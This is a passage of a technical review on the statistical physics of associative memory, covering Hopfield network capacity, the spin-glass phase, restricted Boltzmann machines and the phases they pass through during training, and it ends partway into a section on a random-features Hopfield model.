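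Mathematical proofs cover a smaller range of loads. Charles Newman showed in 1988 that an energy barrier surrounds every pattern at loads up to 0.056. Dasha Loukianova raised the figure to 0.071, and Michel Talagrand to 0.08. Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi reached 0.113 in *On the Critical Capacity of the Hopfield Model* (2000) by studying the joint distribution of the fields on all the neurons. They proved that a stable state exists near a pattern, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows, whenever a certain inequality holds, and they checked the inequality numerically up to that load. They also derived the fraction of wrong neurons at small loads, $\sqrt{\alpha/2\pi}\,e^{-1/(2\alpha)}$, which matches the replica result exactly.

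*The Retrieval Phase of the Hopfield Model* gives rigorous estimates of the maximum load at nonzero temperature, which follow the expected power law near $T=1$. It also precisely locates the minima near the patterns and shows that each pattern has only one unless the temperature is too low. For perfect recall, McEliece and colleagues proved the $N/\ln N$ scaling of the capacity in 1987, and Feng and colleagues later confirmed $N/(2\ln N)$ as a rigorous lower bound.

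The linear bounds from Newman to Feng and colleagues all guarantee that recall works up to some load, but they don't establish what happens above it. The evidence that every pattern is suddenly lost at a load of 0.138 comes from the replica method, Stojnic's calculation and simulations.

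## What the spin-glass phase is, and what it is confused with

An overloaded Hopfield network fails to recall its stored patterns but still moves towards low-energy states, and physicists call this phase a spin glass. Recall can also fail for other reasons, and the final state often looks similar. Telling these cases apart requires an exact definition and a suitable measurement for each.

### Frozen spins that match no pattern

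Sherrington, in *Spin Glasses*, sorts the phases of a random magnet by the magnetisation $m$ and the freezing parameter $q$. In a paramagnet both are zero, in a ferromagnet both are non-zero, and in a spin glass $q$ is positive while $m$ is zero. In the Hopfield model, $m$ becomes the overlap with a stored pattern, and in the spin-glass phase it is zero for every pattern. In theory, the network in this phase also has very many low-energy states, and two runs with the same couplings usually end in different ones.

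In the spin-glass phase, a state's overlaps with the stored patterns go to zero as $N$ grows, but they are not exactly zero in a finite network. At a load of 0.2 and zero temperature, the replica-symmetric equations give a typical overlap of $2.8/\sqrt N$ between a glassy state and a stored pattern. In a network of 1,000 neurons this is 0.09, and the largest of the 200 overlaps is about 0.26, which could be mistaken for a weak memory. In a network of 100,000 neurons the largest is about 0.04. Showing that $m$ is zero therefore requires simulations at several sizes.

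A random state has a typical overlap of only $1/\sqrt N$ with each pattern, so the glassy state is correlated with the patterns. It overlaps slightly with all of them rather than strongly with one, and at this load its squared overlaps add up to 1.55, compared with 0.2 for a random state and 1.2 for a stored pattern. The energy falls as this sum grows, so the glassy state has lower energy than a stored pattern.

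### Many states instead of one

A researcher can detect the many states by running several copies of a network with the same couplings and independent noise, then measuring the overlap between each pair. In the one-pattern ferromagnet, every copy ends near the pattern or its inverse, so the overlap takes only two values, $+m^2$ and $-m^2$. In a spin glass, two copies in the same state have an overlap of $q$, and copies in different states can have any overlap between $-q$ and $q$. This spread is the physical meaning of replica symmetry breaking. Giorgio Parisi's solution describes the overlap with a distribution instead of the single number used in the replica-symmetric calculation.

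Parisi's solution also arranges the states in a hierarchy. For any three states, the two smallest pairwise overlaps are equal. Sherrington compares this to an evolutionary tree, in which the similarity of two species depends on how far back their last common ancestor lived.

Montemurro, Tamarit and colleagues, in *Out of Equilibrium Dynamics of the Hopfield Model in its spin-glass phase*, measured the distribution of overlaps in networks of 128 neurons storing 128 patterns, at 0.4 times the freezing temperature $T_g$. They started 15 copies from random states and repeated this for 744 sets of patterns and noise. At first the overlaps formed a bell curve around zero. After 16 sweeps through the network they were spread almost evenly. Later, two peaks grew at about $\pm0.73$, and the distribution between them stayed above zero. Replica-symmetric theory predicts peaks at $\pm0.62$. Networks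 this small are not enough to establish what happens at infinite size, but the positions of the peaks and the nonzero distribution between them are both evidence against replica symmetry.

### A glass with nothing stored

The natural comparison is the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, whose independent random couplings encode no patterns. Parisi's solution gives peaks at 0.76 at the same relative temperature, close to the value Montemurro and colleagues measured in the Hopfield model.

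A Hopfield coupling is a sum of $P$ random signs divided by $N$, so its variance is $\alpha/N$. A Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with that variance freezes at $T=\sqrt\alpha$, whereas the Hopfield model freezes at $T=1+\sqrt\alpha$. At a load of $\alpha=100$ these temperatures are 10 and 11. At $\alpha=0.2$ they are 0.45 and 1.45, so at low load the stored patterns strongly affect the freezing temperature.

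The difference comes from correlations between couplings. For three neurons, the product $J_{12}J_{23}J_{31}$ averages to zero when the couplings are independent. Under the Hebb rule, each pattern adds $+1/N^3$ to the average, because every neuron's value enters twice and the signs cancel. The average is $1/\sqrt P$ of the product's typical size, or 10% for 100 patterns. Triangles of neurons are therefore slightly less likely to be frustrated than they would be with independent couplings. The effect on each triangle is small, but the network has about $N^3/6$ triangles.

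Montemurro and colleagues compared the two models at loads of 0.2, 1, 10 and 100 and found that they behave similarly at long times at all four. They concluded that the energy landscapes differ mainly far from the deepest basins, in the regions that a network crosses first when it starts from a random state.

### Telling the glass from its neighbours

A paramagnet and a spin glass are hard to tell apart in a single snapshot, since both show irregular spins that match no stored pattern. Overlaps between copies of the network distinguish the two, because these overlaps shrink as $1/\sqrt N$ in a paramagnet but stay spread out in a glass. Taking the absolute value of each overlap avoids the error that arises when a small network flips to its inverse.

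**Metastable retrieval.** At zero temperature and loads between about 0.05 and 0.138, the patterns are stable but are not the lowest-energy states. A network that starts from a random state will usually end in the glass, so a researcher who tests only random starts may wrongly conclude that the patterns are gone. The deciding test is to start at a pattern and check whether the overlap stays high as $N$ grows. Comparing the energy reached from each start shows which state is lower. Proofs of separate equilibrium states for the patterns cover only very small loads, according to *The Retrieval Phase of the Hopfield Model*.

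A network can also settle into a mixture of a few stored patterns, even when it stores very little. Coolen simulated 841 neurons with 10 stored patterns, a load of 0.012. The network recovered a stored pattern when started from a copy with 40% of its spins flipped. When started from a random state, it settled into a stable mixture, partly because the patterns resembled each other. Although this final state was not a stored pattern, the network was far from the spin-glass phase.

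For random patterns at very low load, a symmetric mixture of three has the same overlap $m$ with each, and $m$ satisfies

$$m=\tfrac14\left[\tanh\frac{3m}{T}+\tanh\frac{m}{T}\right].$$

At zero temperature, the majority state of three patterns has an overlap of one half with each of them, whatever the size of the network, whereas a glassy state's overlaps shrink as the network grows. Heating provides a second test, because the three-pattern mixture becomes unstable above $T\approx0.46$, while single patterns remain stable up to $T=1$.

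Some memory networks lose accuracy gradually as they store more patterns, without any change of phase, and this can be mistaken for the spin-glass transition. For example, if old couplings decay whenever the network stores something new, the oldest patterns fade first and recent ones survive. In the Hopfield model, all patterns fail together. To distinguish gradual forgetting from a true transition, plot the final overlap against load for several network sizes. At a true transition, the curve steepens into a jump as $N$ grows.

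Musa, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory in a Nonlinear Optical Hopfield Neural Network*, stored handwritten digits in an optical network with four-neuron interactions. Above the critical number of patterns, accuracy fell smoothly, to about 0.87 with 15 digits. Two of the 15 had converged to a mixture, which accounts for the drop, since 13/15 is 0.87. The decline thus came from individual patterns merging, which does not require a spin-glass phase.

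The table gives the values expected in a large network at low temperature, or at high temperature for the paramagnet.

| Condition | Overlap m with a stored pattern | Freezing parameter q | Overlap between two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramagnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval, patterns lowest | Near 1 with one pattern | Near 1 | ±q in the same pattern or its inverse, 0 in different patterns |
| Metastable retrieval | Near 1 from a pattern, 0 from a random start | Above 0 | q if both start at the same pattern, spread out if both start at random |
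| Mixture of three patterns | About ½ with each of the three | Near 1 | q in the same mixture, about ½ between the mixture and one of its patterns |
| Spin glass | 0 with every pattern | Above 0 | Any value from −q to q |
| Gradual forgetting | Falls smoothly with load | No characteristic value | No characteristic value |

### Starting an overloaded network from a pattern

In the spin-glass phase $m$ is zero in equilibrium, but a real network may never reach equilibrium. An overloaded network that starts near a pattern recalls it temporarily, and this recall fades very slowly. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* treats continuous-valued neurons and finds that the overlap still appeared to be above zero at the latest times the calculation could reach. The calculation cannot determine the overlap's final value, because the computing time grows with the square of the simulated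 time. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky had found a similar remaining overlap in simulations of two-valued neurons. Temporary recall also occurs below the load limit if the network starts outside a basin of attraction, so it does not by itself show that a network is overloaded.

A remnant of a stored pattern is also weak evidence of memory, because a glass retains a trace of almost any starting state. Montemurro and colleagues started networks of 500 neurons, at a load of 1, with all spins up, a state that was not one of the stored patterns. The magnetisation decayed as a power of time, and the exponent increased in proportion to temperature, as in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. A remnant counts as memory of a pattern only if it is larger than the one an unrelated state leaves in the same network.

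The slow decay is part of a wider phenomenon called ageing. Montemurro and colleagues suddenly cooled networks of 1,000 neurons from random states, let them run for a waiting time of between 2 and 8,192 sweeps, and then measured how quickly they moved away from the state they had reached. In the glass, networks that had waited longer moved away more slowly, whereas in equilibrium the waiting time would make no difference. After a further time equal to the waiting time, the overlap with the state reached at the end of the wait was always roughly 0.6.

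Ageing thus appears in the glassy phase without any use of the stored patterns, and it means the network's state depends on its history. The result is least certain at a load of 0.2, near the edge of the retrieval phase, because the measurements there still changed with network size at 4,000 neurons. Montemurro and colleagues therefore had to extrapolate to an infinite network.

### Vector neurons and the first step of recall

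A glassy network may still show some recall when recall is judged after a single update. *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation* (Nicoletti, D'Amico and Negri, 2025) replaces each two-valued neuron with a fixed-length arrow in $d$ dimensions. Each pattern assigns a random direction to every neuron, and at each update a neuron turns to align with its field. With $d=1$ the model is the ordinary Hopfield network.

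The critical load is 0.051 for $d=3$ and about 0.009 for $d=16$, and it approaches $4/(27d)$, or about $0.148/d$, for large $d$. It falls with $d$ because a weak extra field turns every arrow a little, whereas it flips only a few two-valued neurons. The feedback factor $C$, the growth of an unwanted overlap per round of feedback, is therefore close to $1-1/d$ even at very low load. Summing the rounds multiplies the unwanted overlaps by $1/(1-C)\approx d$ and the noise variance by about $d^2$. Relative to the signal, the variance is $\alpha/d$ before feedback and about $\alpha d$ after it, so stable recall fails at a load proportional to $1/d$.

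The first update happens before any feedback, so only the smaller noise matters. For large $d$, a network that starts with an overlap $m_0$ has after one simultaneous update of all neurons the overlap

$$m_1=\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{m_0^2+\alpha/d}} .$$

The step raises the overlap with the pattern whenever $m_0^2+\alpha/d<1$, where $m_0$ is the starting overlap. A network of 10,000 neurons with $d=100$ can hold about 15 patterns as stable states. With 100,000 patterns stored, a load of 10, one step still raises an overlap of 0.3 to 0.69, but it lowers the overlap of an exact copy from 1 to 0.95. In simulations at a load of 0.5, Nicoletti and colleagues found that the overlap also peaked after one step, then fell toward zero as the network entered a glassy state.

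Ordinary two-valued neurons show a weaker version of the effect. One update step improves a faint match at loads up to $2/\pi$, or 0.637, which is more than four times the limit for stable recall. Coolen obtains the same number by assuming that the neurons' states remain uncorrelated after every step. This assumption is wrong for a fully connected network. It holds over any fixed number of steps in certain networks with most of their connections cut, if the load counts patterns per remaining connection, because correlations build up too slowly there.

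Glassy states are also easier to find with vector neurons, because mixtures of patterns are never stable. Nicoletti and colleagues found that memory and glassy states also differ in their softest deformations. For $d=3$, these concentrate on a few neurons in a memory state, mostly those that match the pattern worst, and spread over the whole network in a glassy state.

### Glassy states used as memories

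Another approach uses the glass's own low-energy states as the memories. In *High-capacity associative memory in a quantum-optical spin glass*, Marsh, Atri Schuller and colleagues (2025) built a network of up to 20 spins from clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms between two mirrors. The atoms in each cloud arrange themselves in one of two checkerboard patterns, which serve as spin up and spin down. Light bouncing between the mirrors couples every pair of clouds, with a sign and strength that depend on their positions. The experimenters moved the clouds to get different random networks and did not train the couplings.

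To find the memories of a 16-spin network, the experimenters applied up to 400 random inputs and grouped the states in which it settled, which gave 51 candidates on average. They then flipped spins in the input and measured how often the network returned to each candidate. A candidate counted as a memory only if it tolerated an average of at least one flipped spin with a recall probability of 50%. The 16-spin networks held 11.9 memories on average, compared with 3.6 for simulated Hopfield networks of the same size. One network held 14 memories, then 25 after the experimenters loosened the traps holding its atoms, about seven times the Hopfield figure.

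Marsh and colleagues attribute the increase to two features of the dynamics. The first is that, as theory predicts for their system, flips that release more energy happen faster, so the network tends to follow the steepest descent and reach the same minimum each time. In the usual simulation of a Hopfield network, any flip that lowers the energy is equally likely to come next, so one starting state can lead to several minima. Simulations of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model match the measured capacities with steepest descent but not with the usual dynamics. This evidence is indirect because the experimenters did not record the individual flips. The second is that the light pushes the clouds slightly out of place during recall, which changes the couplings and, in simulations, deepens the minimum the network is approaching.

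The extra memories have smaller basins. In the network with 14 memories, the average memory tolerated 2.1 flipped spins, compared with 3.9 in the Hopfield network. More importantly, nobody chose these memories. The experiment shows that a glassy system can complete damaged patterns reliably, but not that it can store 25 patterns supplied by a user. Sixteen spins are also far too few to test how the advantage scales.

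### What a glassy network has lost

Calling a network "glassy" may mean that only its lowest states are glassy, as in metastable retrieval, or that all the states it can settle into are, as in the spin-glass phase. In metastable retrieval the network can still settle into a state that identifies a single pattern, but in the spin-glass phase no equilibrium or metastable state does.

The couplings still contain the patterns. Adding $\alpha$ to each diagonal entry of the coupling matrix gives the full Hebb sum. If the network stores fewer patterns than it has neurons, this matrix gives zero when applied to any state perpendicular to all the patterns. The matrix can therefore be used to test whether the network has stored a given state. A stored pattern has no component in those perpendicular directions, while a random state at a load of 0.5 has half its squared length there. The test works at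 loads far above 0.138, although the network's dynamics can no longer recall any pattern stably.

Setting all non-zero eigenvalues of the same matrix to 1 and then removing the diagonal restores recall, making every stored pattern exactly stable up to a load of 1. This is the pseudoinverse rule, and it can be computed from the old couplings without the patterns. A network in a spin-glass phase may therefore still hold information from training in its weights.

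## Restricted Boltzmann machines: stored patterns become learned features

The Hebb rule requires patterns that are known in advance, while a restricted Boltzmann machine learns its patterns from data. In one version, the trained machine is exactly a Hopfield network whose patterns are the learned features. This equivalence suggests that the phases of the Hopfield model carry over, though the theory of those phases assumes random patterns and trained weights are not random.

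### Two layers and a training rule

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has $N$ visible units, which hold a data item such as the pixels of an image, and $M$ hidden units, which respond to features in it. A weight $w_{i\mu}$ connects visible unit $i$ to hidden unit $\mu$ and acts in both directions. No connections exist within a layer, hence the word "restricted". A joint state of the two layers has the energy

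$$E(v,h)=-\sum_{i,\mu}w_{i\mu}v_ih_\mu-\sum_i g_iv_i+\sum_\mu U(h_\mu),$$

and the machine visits it with a probability proportional to $e^{-E}$. The field $g_i$ biases a visible unit, and the function $U$ determines which values a hidden unit prefers. Once the visible units are fixed, the hidden units are independent of one another, and the reverse is also true. A program can therefore sample the machine by alternating between layers. Each hidden unit receives the input $I_\mu=\sum_i w_{i\mu}v_i$ and draws a value that depends only on this input, and then the visible units do the same with the input from the hidden layer.

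Training adjusts the weights to make the data as probable as possible, which leads to the update

$$\Delta w_{i\mu}\propto\langle v_ih_\mu\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle v_ih_\mu\rangle_{\text{model}} .$$

The program computes the first average with the visible units held at training examples, and the second with the machine running freely. When the two averages are equal for every weight, the machine reproduces these correlations in the data.

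The second average is the hard one to compute because it requires samples from equilibrium. Decelle and Furtlehner (2020), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory*, explain that the difficulty depends on the machine's phase. Sampling is easy in a paramagnet, but in a spin glass the runs stay stuck for exponentially long times in minima unrelated to the data, which makes the update wrong. In practice, programs use short runs that start from training examples or continue from earlier runs.

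### A Hopfield network with the hidden layer integrated out

Let the visible units be spins $s_i=\pm1$, set the fields to zero, and choose $U(h)=h^2/2$. Each hidden unit is then a Gaussian variable with mean $I_\mu$ and variance 1. To get the probability of a visible state alone, integrate over all values of the hidden units. They do not interact, so each contributes its own factor:

$$\int e^{-h^2/2+I_\mu h}\,dh=\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{I_\mu^2/2}.$$

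Multiplying the $M$ factors gives

$$P(s)\propto\exp\Big(\frac12\sum_\mu I_\mu^2\Big)=\exp\Big(\frac12\sum_{i,j}\Big[\sum_\mu w_{i\mu}w_{j\mu}\Big]s_is_j\Big).$$

With the hidden layer marginalized out, the visible units interact directly through the couplings $\sum_\mu w_{i\mu}w_{j\mu}$, which follow the Hebb rule with the weight vectors as patterns. Writing $w_{i\mu}=\xi_i^\mu/\sqrt{NT}$ turns the exponent into $\frac{N}{2T}\sum_\mu m_\mu^2$, which is the Hopfield energy divided by $-T$, up to a constant. The number of hidden units is the number of patterns, so the aspect ratio $M/N$ is the load. The size of the weights sets the temperature, and larger weights correspond to a lower temperature.

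Each hidden unit has mean $\sqrt{N/T}\,m_\mu$, so it measures the overlap with pattern $\mu$. In a network of 1,000 neurons at $T=0.5$ with few patterns, the hidden unit for the recalled pattern has a value near 43, while the others stay within a few units of zero.

Barra, Bernacchia and colleagues (2011), in *On the equivalence of Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, checked the result by simulating a machine with 1,000 visible units and random $\pm1$ patterns, starting from one of the patterns. At $T=2$ the machine recalled nothing. At $T=0.5$ and $T=0.1$ the results were consistent with the Hopfield limits of about 60 and 140 patterns. They tried only 50, 100, 150 and 200 hidden units, so the simulations only bracket these limits.

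They also concluded that an RBM should have at most $0.14N$ hidden units, because a machine with too many is in the spin-glass phase, which they identified with overfitting. Their simulations do not test this, because they used random weights and no training. The limit of 0.138 applies to random patterns that the network recalls one at a time, and a trained machine need not meet either condition.

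The patterns of a Gaussian machine are also not unique, because rotating the weight vectors into suitable combinations of one another leaves the couplings unchanged. Decelle and Furtlehner describe an experiment in which RBMs trained on data from a Hopfield model found the space spanned by the true patterns, but the individual weight vectors overlapped only weakly with those patterns. An inference method that assumed discrete patterns recovered them exactly.

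Cocco, Monasson and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks*, give the patterns that best fit a data set when the couplings are weak. Each pattern is a rescaled eigenvector of the data's correlation matrix, with a strength proportional to $\sqrt{1-1/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The features are thus close to the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Eigenvalues below 1 require patterns that raise the energy, which a Gaussian machine with real weights cannot represent.

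### Hidden units and weights that allow recall

For a general hidden unit, the term $I^2/2$ in the exponent becomes

$$\Gamma(I)=\ln\int e^{-U(h)+Ih}\,dh .$$

If $\Gamma$ is not quadratic, the visible units interact in larger groups as well as in pairs. *Phase Diagram of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Generalised Hopfield Networks* (Barra, Genovese and colleagues, 2017) shows that whether recall is possible depends on how fast $\Gamma$ grows at large inputs. Settling near one pattern reduces the visible layer's entropy by an amount proportional to $N$, so the energy gained must also be proportional to $N$. A recalled pattern gives its hidden unit an input $I$ of order $\sqrt N$. For a Gaussian hidden unit, the gain is $I^2/2$, which is of order $N$. For a $\pm1$ hidden unit, $\Gamma$ grows only as $|I|$, so the gain is of order $\sqrt N$ and recall fails, even with a single pattern.

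Hidden units between these extremes do allow recall. Barra, Genovese and colleagues used units whose distribution has two Gaussian peaks, each of variance $\Omega$, with a total variance of 1. At low load, recall starts at a temperature of $\Omega$ instead of 1. At zero temperature, the maximum load is the same for every positive $\Omega$. They give it as 0.12 of the total number of units in both layers, which is equivalent to the usual 0.138 per visible unit.

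The same calculation covers real-valued weights, which any machine trained by gradient steps has. With Gaussian hidden units, the freezing temperature $T_g=1+\sqrt\alpha$ is the same for every weight distribution of a given variance. But the maximum load for recall depends strongly on the distribution, and falls rapidly to zero as the weights change from $\pm1$ to Gaussian. Gaussian patterns can be recalled only if their number is negligible compared with $N$, and the overlap at zero temperature is then $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80.

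The feedback factor $C$ explains the loss. At zero temperature, it depends only on how many neurons have a field near zero. With $\pm1$ patterns at low load, the field has the same strength at every neuron, so none are near zero and $C$ is practically zero. With Gaussian patterns, the field on a neuron is proportional to its own pattern entry, and many entries are near zero, so $C=\sqrt{2/\pi}/m$. This equals 1 at $m=\sqrt{2/\pi}$, where the series $1+C+C^2+\dots$ diverges and any positive load destroys recall.

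Recall survives at low load, and Barra, Genovese and colleagues take this as a sign that trained machines are robust, since practitioners often use few hidden units to avoid overfitting. Many successful machines have too many hidden units for this argument to apply, and they work differently.

### Sparse weights and the compositional phase

Neurons that receive almost no field from the recalled pattern make Gaussian patterns unstable, but they can also let a network match several patterns at once. If a pattern's entries are exactly zero on most neurons, those neurons can align with other patterns, and the network can match each pattern on its own part of the visible layer.

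Tubiana and Monasson (2017), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, worked out when this happens in a machine with random sparse weights. Each weight is $+1/\sqrt N$ or $-1/\sqrt N$ with probability $p/2$ each, and zero otherwise, so $p$ is the fraction of non-zero weights. The visible units are 0 or 1, and a uniform field $g$ acts on them. The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLU), which output $I-\theta$ when their input $I$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and zero otherwise. They used the replica method, assuming replica symmetry, to compute the lowest energy of states with $L$ strongly active hidden units at zero temperature, and found three phases.

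| Phase | Strongly active hidden units | Lowest energy as L grows |
|---|---|---|
| Ferromagnetic | One, as in Hopfield recall | Rises |
| Spin glass | None; all respond weakly and incoherently | Does not depend on L |
| Compositional | Many, but far fewer than $M$ | Falls, then rises, with a minimum at $L=\ell^*/p$ |

The number $\ell^*$ depends on the threshold, the field and the aspect ratio. Because $L$ is proportional to $1/p$, the machine needs more features to build one visible state when the features are sparser.

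The compositional phase requires small $p$, a threshold of order $\sqrt p$ and a field of order $p$. A field that is too strong favours the ferromagnetic phase, and one that is too weak favours the glass. The effective temperature must also be below about $p$, because the input from the active features to each visible unit is only of that order.

The threshold controls how large $M/N$ can be. A hidden unit whose feature is absent from the visible state still receives a random input, with standard deviation $\sqrt{pq}$, where $q$ is the fraction of visible units that are on. In a Hopfield network, hidden units are linear and pass all of this noise back to the visible layer. With a threshold, the mean squared activity of these units is

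$$r=\frac{pq}{(1-C)^2}\,H\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\sqrt{pq}}\right),\qquad H(x)=\big\langle\max(z-x,0)^2\big\rangle_z .$$

The first factor has the same form as in the Hopfield model. The second, which comes from the ReLU, is 0.5 at zero threshold, 0.075 at a threshold of one standard deviation of the random input, and 0.006 at two. The noise reaching each visible unit has variance $(M/N)\,p\,r$, so reducing $r$ tenfold allows about ten times as many hidden units at the same noise. Tubiana and Monasson conclude that a high enough threshold makes the maximum aspect ratio arbitrarily large.

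The threshold can do this without silencing the active features because their inputs are much larger. With the threshold of $1.5\sqrt p$ that Tubiana and Monasson estimated for handwritten digits, $p=0.1$, and 13% of 784 pixels on, the random input has a standard deviation of 0.11 and the threshold is 0.47. A feature that matches the image perfectly receives an input of 1.4. But the input from a partial match can fall below the threshold, and Decelle and Furtlehner note that, for dense weights, raising the threshold increases capacity but shrinks the basins of attraction.

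Tubiana and Monasson tested the theory in simulations with 10,000 visible units, starting 7,500 runs from states that overlapped strongly with different numbers of features. States with several active features were stable, as the theory predicted, and the measured overlaps agreed closely with the calculated ones.

Linear hidden units can also recall several sparse patterns at once, but only at a tiny load. For 784 visible units and $p=0.1$, Tubiana and Monasson put the limit of an earlier theory at about 0.0002 patterns per unit, which is less than one pattern in total. Sparse weights make it possible to combine features, but having many features to choose from also requires the threshold.

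### Machines trained on digits and proteins

Tubiana and Monasson trained an RBM with 400 ReLU hidden units on MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. The RBM's aspect ratio was 400/784, or 0.51, almost four times the Hopfield limit, yet it generated realistic digits. The learned features look like short pen strokes. In a typical generated digit, about 240 hidden units were silent and about 20 were strongly active.

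During training, the fraction $p$ of non-zero weights fell from 1 to about 0.1 without a sparsity penalty, while the remaining weights grew. Trained weights are never exactly zero, so $p$ is estimated from how unevenly the weights are distributed. The effective temperature, which follows from the size of the weights, fell from 10 to roughly 0.014, well below $p$.

To test the relation $L=\ell^*/p$, Tubiana and Monasson trained about 100 machines with penalties that produced different sparsities. The number of active hidden units followed the predicted $1/p$ dependence over a tenfold range of $p$. This is the strongest evidence for the theory, because the theory fixes the form of the relation. The absolute values are weaker evidence, since they adjusted the field to match the fraction of pixels that are on and chose the threshold to place the capacity at 0.5. The simple theory also gave the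 wrong overlaps between images and features. Central pixels connect to many more hidden units than border pixels, and the agreement improved once the random model included this difference.

A trained machine does not simply store its training examples as energy minima. When it starts from an MNIST image and moves downhill in energy, it stops at a minimum about 7 pixels away, whether or not the image was in the training set. It can change one digit into another by replacing a few strokes at a time, whereas a Hopfield network must cross a high energy barrier between patterns. Cocco and colleagues report that machines with Gaussian hidden units, the exact counterpart of the Hopfield model, fit MNIST less well.

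Nobody knows the true features of handwritten digits, so Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, used artificial proteins, chains of 27 amino acids that fold on a $3\times3\times3$ lattice. They generated 36,000 sequences that fold into one chosen structure with a probability above 99.5%, and trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on them with 100 hidden units and a penalty on dense weights. Amino acids interact only when they touch, so a feature that links sites in contact corresponds to a real interaction.

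Of the 49 hidden units that focused on two sites, 47 matched a pair in contact. Of the 18 that focused on three sites, 16 matched a genuine triplet. Sparse principal component analysis, a standard method with a similar penalty, got 15 of 25 pairs and 3 of 24 triplets right. A sparse variational autoencoder, another generative network, made almost no mistakes but found only 8 pairs and 6 candidate triplets. The machine also recombined its features to generate sequences that differed from their nearest training example at about 40% of sites and still had a high probability of folding correctly.

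Without the penalty, the weights did not become sparse, and many hidden units responded weakly to each sequence, which resembles the spin-glass phase. But the machine fitted unseen sequences well, so many weakly active hidden units are not enough to diagnose a glass. Adding a moderate penalty lowered the fit only slightly. Tubiana and colleagues conclude that sparse weights are sufficient for the compositional phase but that training need not produce them. Sparse weights appeared without a penalty on MNIST but required one on the proteins.

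### From the paramagnet into the ferromagnet during training

The random-weight theory describes a finished machine. To follow training, Decelle and Furtlehner write the weight matrix as a sum of a few strong modes plus random noise:

$$w_{i\mu}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_i^k\,w_k\,v_\mu^k+\text{noise}.$$

Mode $k$ links a direction $u^k$ in the visible layer to a direction $v^k$ in the hidden layer, with strength $w_k$. If the noise and the modes are both weak, the machine is a paramagnet. Strong noise makes it a spin glass. If one or more modes are strong enough relative to the noise, the machine is ferromagnetic, and its visible states align with those modes. This alignment occurs even with $\pm1$ hidden units, because each mode acts through many hidden units, whose small contributions to the energy add up to order $N$.

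Near the start of training, when the weights are small, each mode obeys

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k(\lambda_k-1),$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along $u^k$. For independent $\pm1$ units the variance is 1 in every direction, so only directions in which the units vary together grow. The growth is exponential and strongly favours the largest variance. While a mode with $\lambda=2$ doubles, one with $\lambda=5$ grows 16-fold. The machine therefore learns the main principal components first and in order, and it enters the ferromagnetic region when the strongest mode is large enough.

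This transition resembles cooling rather than overloading, and the load limit of 0.138 does not apply to it. In a machine with one Gaussian hidden unit, the squared length of the weight vector is $1/T$, so when training lengthens the vector past 1, the machine crosses the same transition as the one-pattern ferromagnet at $T=1$.

Decelle and Furtlehner followed the process on MNIST in a machine with 500 hidden units and a very low learning rate. After the paramagnetic start, all features aligned with a single mode, and the generated images resembled it. More modes then emerged, but each generated image still looked like one learned feature, as in Hopfield recall. Much later the features became localised strokes, and the images looked like digits. They place the machine at this last stage in the compositional phase. They also advise starting with small random weights, because large ones would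 put the untrained machine in the spin-glass phase.

Whether a machine can combine modes depends on how the entries of $u^k$ and $v^k$ are distributed. If the entries are Gaussian, only the strongest mode is stable. If they have nearly equal size, weaker modes can be metastable, but the machine still settles on one mode at a time. If a few entries are much larger than the rest, several modes can be active together. Sparsity thus allows combination here too, although in this model the modes are sparse, not the weights of single hidden units.

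In *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026) describe the same early stages as a series of phase transitions. They solve the training dynamics of a related model without hidden units, in which the visible units take real values with a fixed total squared length. The leading modes of the coupling matrix align with the data one after another, and each then condenses, meaning that typical states acquire a large component along it. These transitions occur during training and as the training settings change. The researchers also find that a machine trained without reaching equilibrium acquires lasting biases.

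According to *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026), the hidden units are interchangeable at first. After the first transition, the weight matrix has rank one, so all hidden units share a single pattern up to a scalar factor. The second transition breaks this symmetry, and the hidden units start to differ. Both transitions are continuous, unlike the abrupt loss of recall in the Hopfield model. Later transitions are harder to interpret in this way.

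### Correlated weights and the end of training

The phase boundaries for random weights rest on the assumption that the weights are independent. Decelle and Furtlehner show that this assumption fails early in training. The singular values of the initial weight matrix follow the known distribution for random matrices, but several soon separate from the rest, which means that the weights have become correlated. Sparsity, threshold and aspect ratio are then no longer enough to predict the phase.

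The protein experiments give an example of how correlations help. Tubiana and colleagues raised the number of hidden units from 1 to 400 for the same 27 sites. The features became more localised up to about 100 hidden units. Beyond that, new units mostly duplicated existing ones, and the number of distinct active features per sequence levelled off at about 12. In a machine with independent random weights, each additional hidden unit adds crosstalk. A duplicate responds to the same feature as the original, so it adds to the signal when the feature is present.

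The model with a few strong modes allows correlated weights, but it assumes that the number of modes stays fixed as the network grows. On MNIST, the number of learned modes kept increasing throughout Decelle and Furtlehner's training. They leave open whether the machine eventually enters a spin glass or some other disordered phase, or overfits. Starting the machine at its training examples would help distinguish memorisation from a spin glass, as the same test does for metastable retrieval.

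## Networks that recover hidden features from stored examples

The exact theory for random patterns does not apply to a trained Boltzmann machine, because its weights become correlated early in training. *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (Negri, Lauditi and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by keeping the Hebb rule and putting the structure into the data. Its examples are random mixtures of a fixed set of hidden features. As the number of examples grows, the network first becomes a glass and can no longer retrieve them. With still more examples, and few enough features, the features become attractors, even though the network stored only the examples.

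### Examples mixed from hidden features

The model has $D$ features. Feature $k$ assigns a random value $f_i^k=\pm1$ to each neuron $i$. To make example $\nu$, draw one coefficient $c_k^\nu$ per feature from a bell curve, add up the features with these weights, and keep only the signs:

$$\xi_i^\nu=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1{\sqrt D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}c_k^\nu f_i^k\Big).$$

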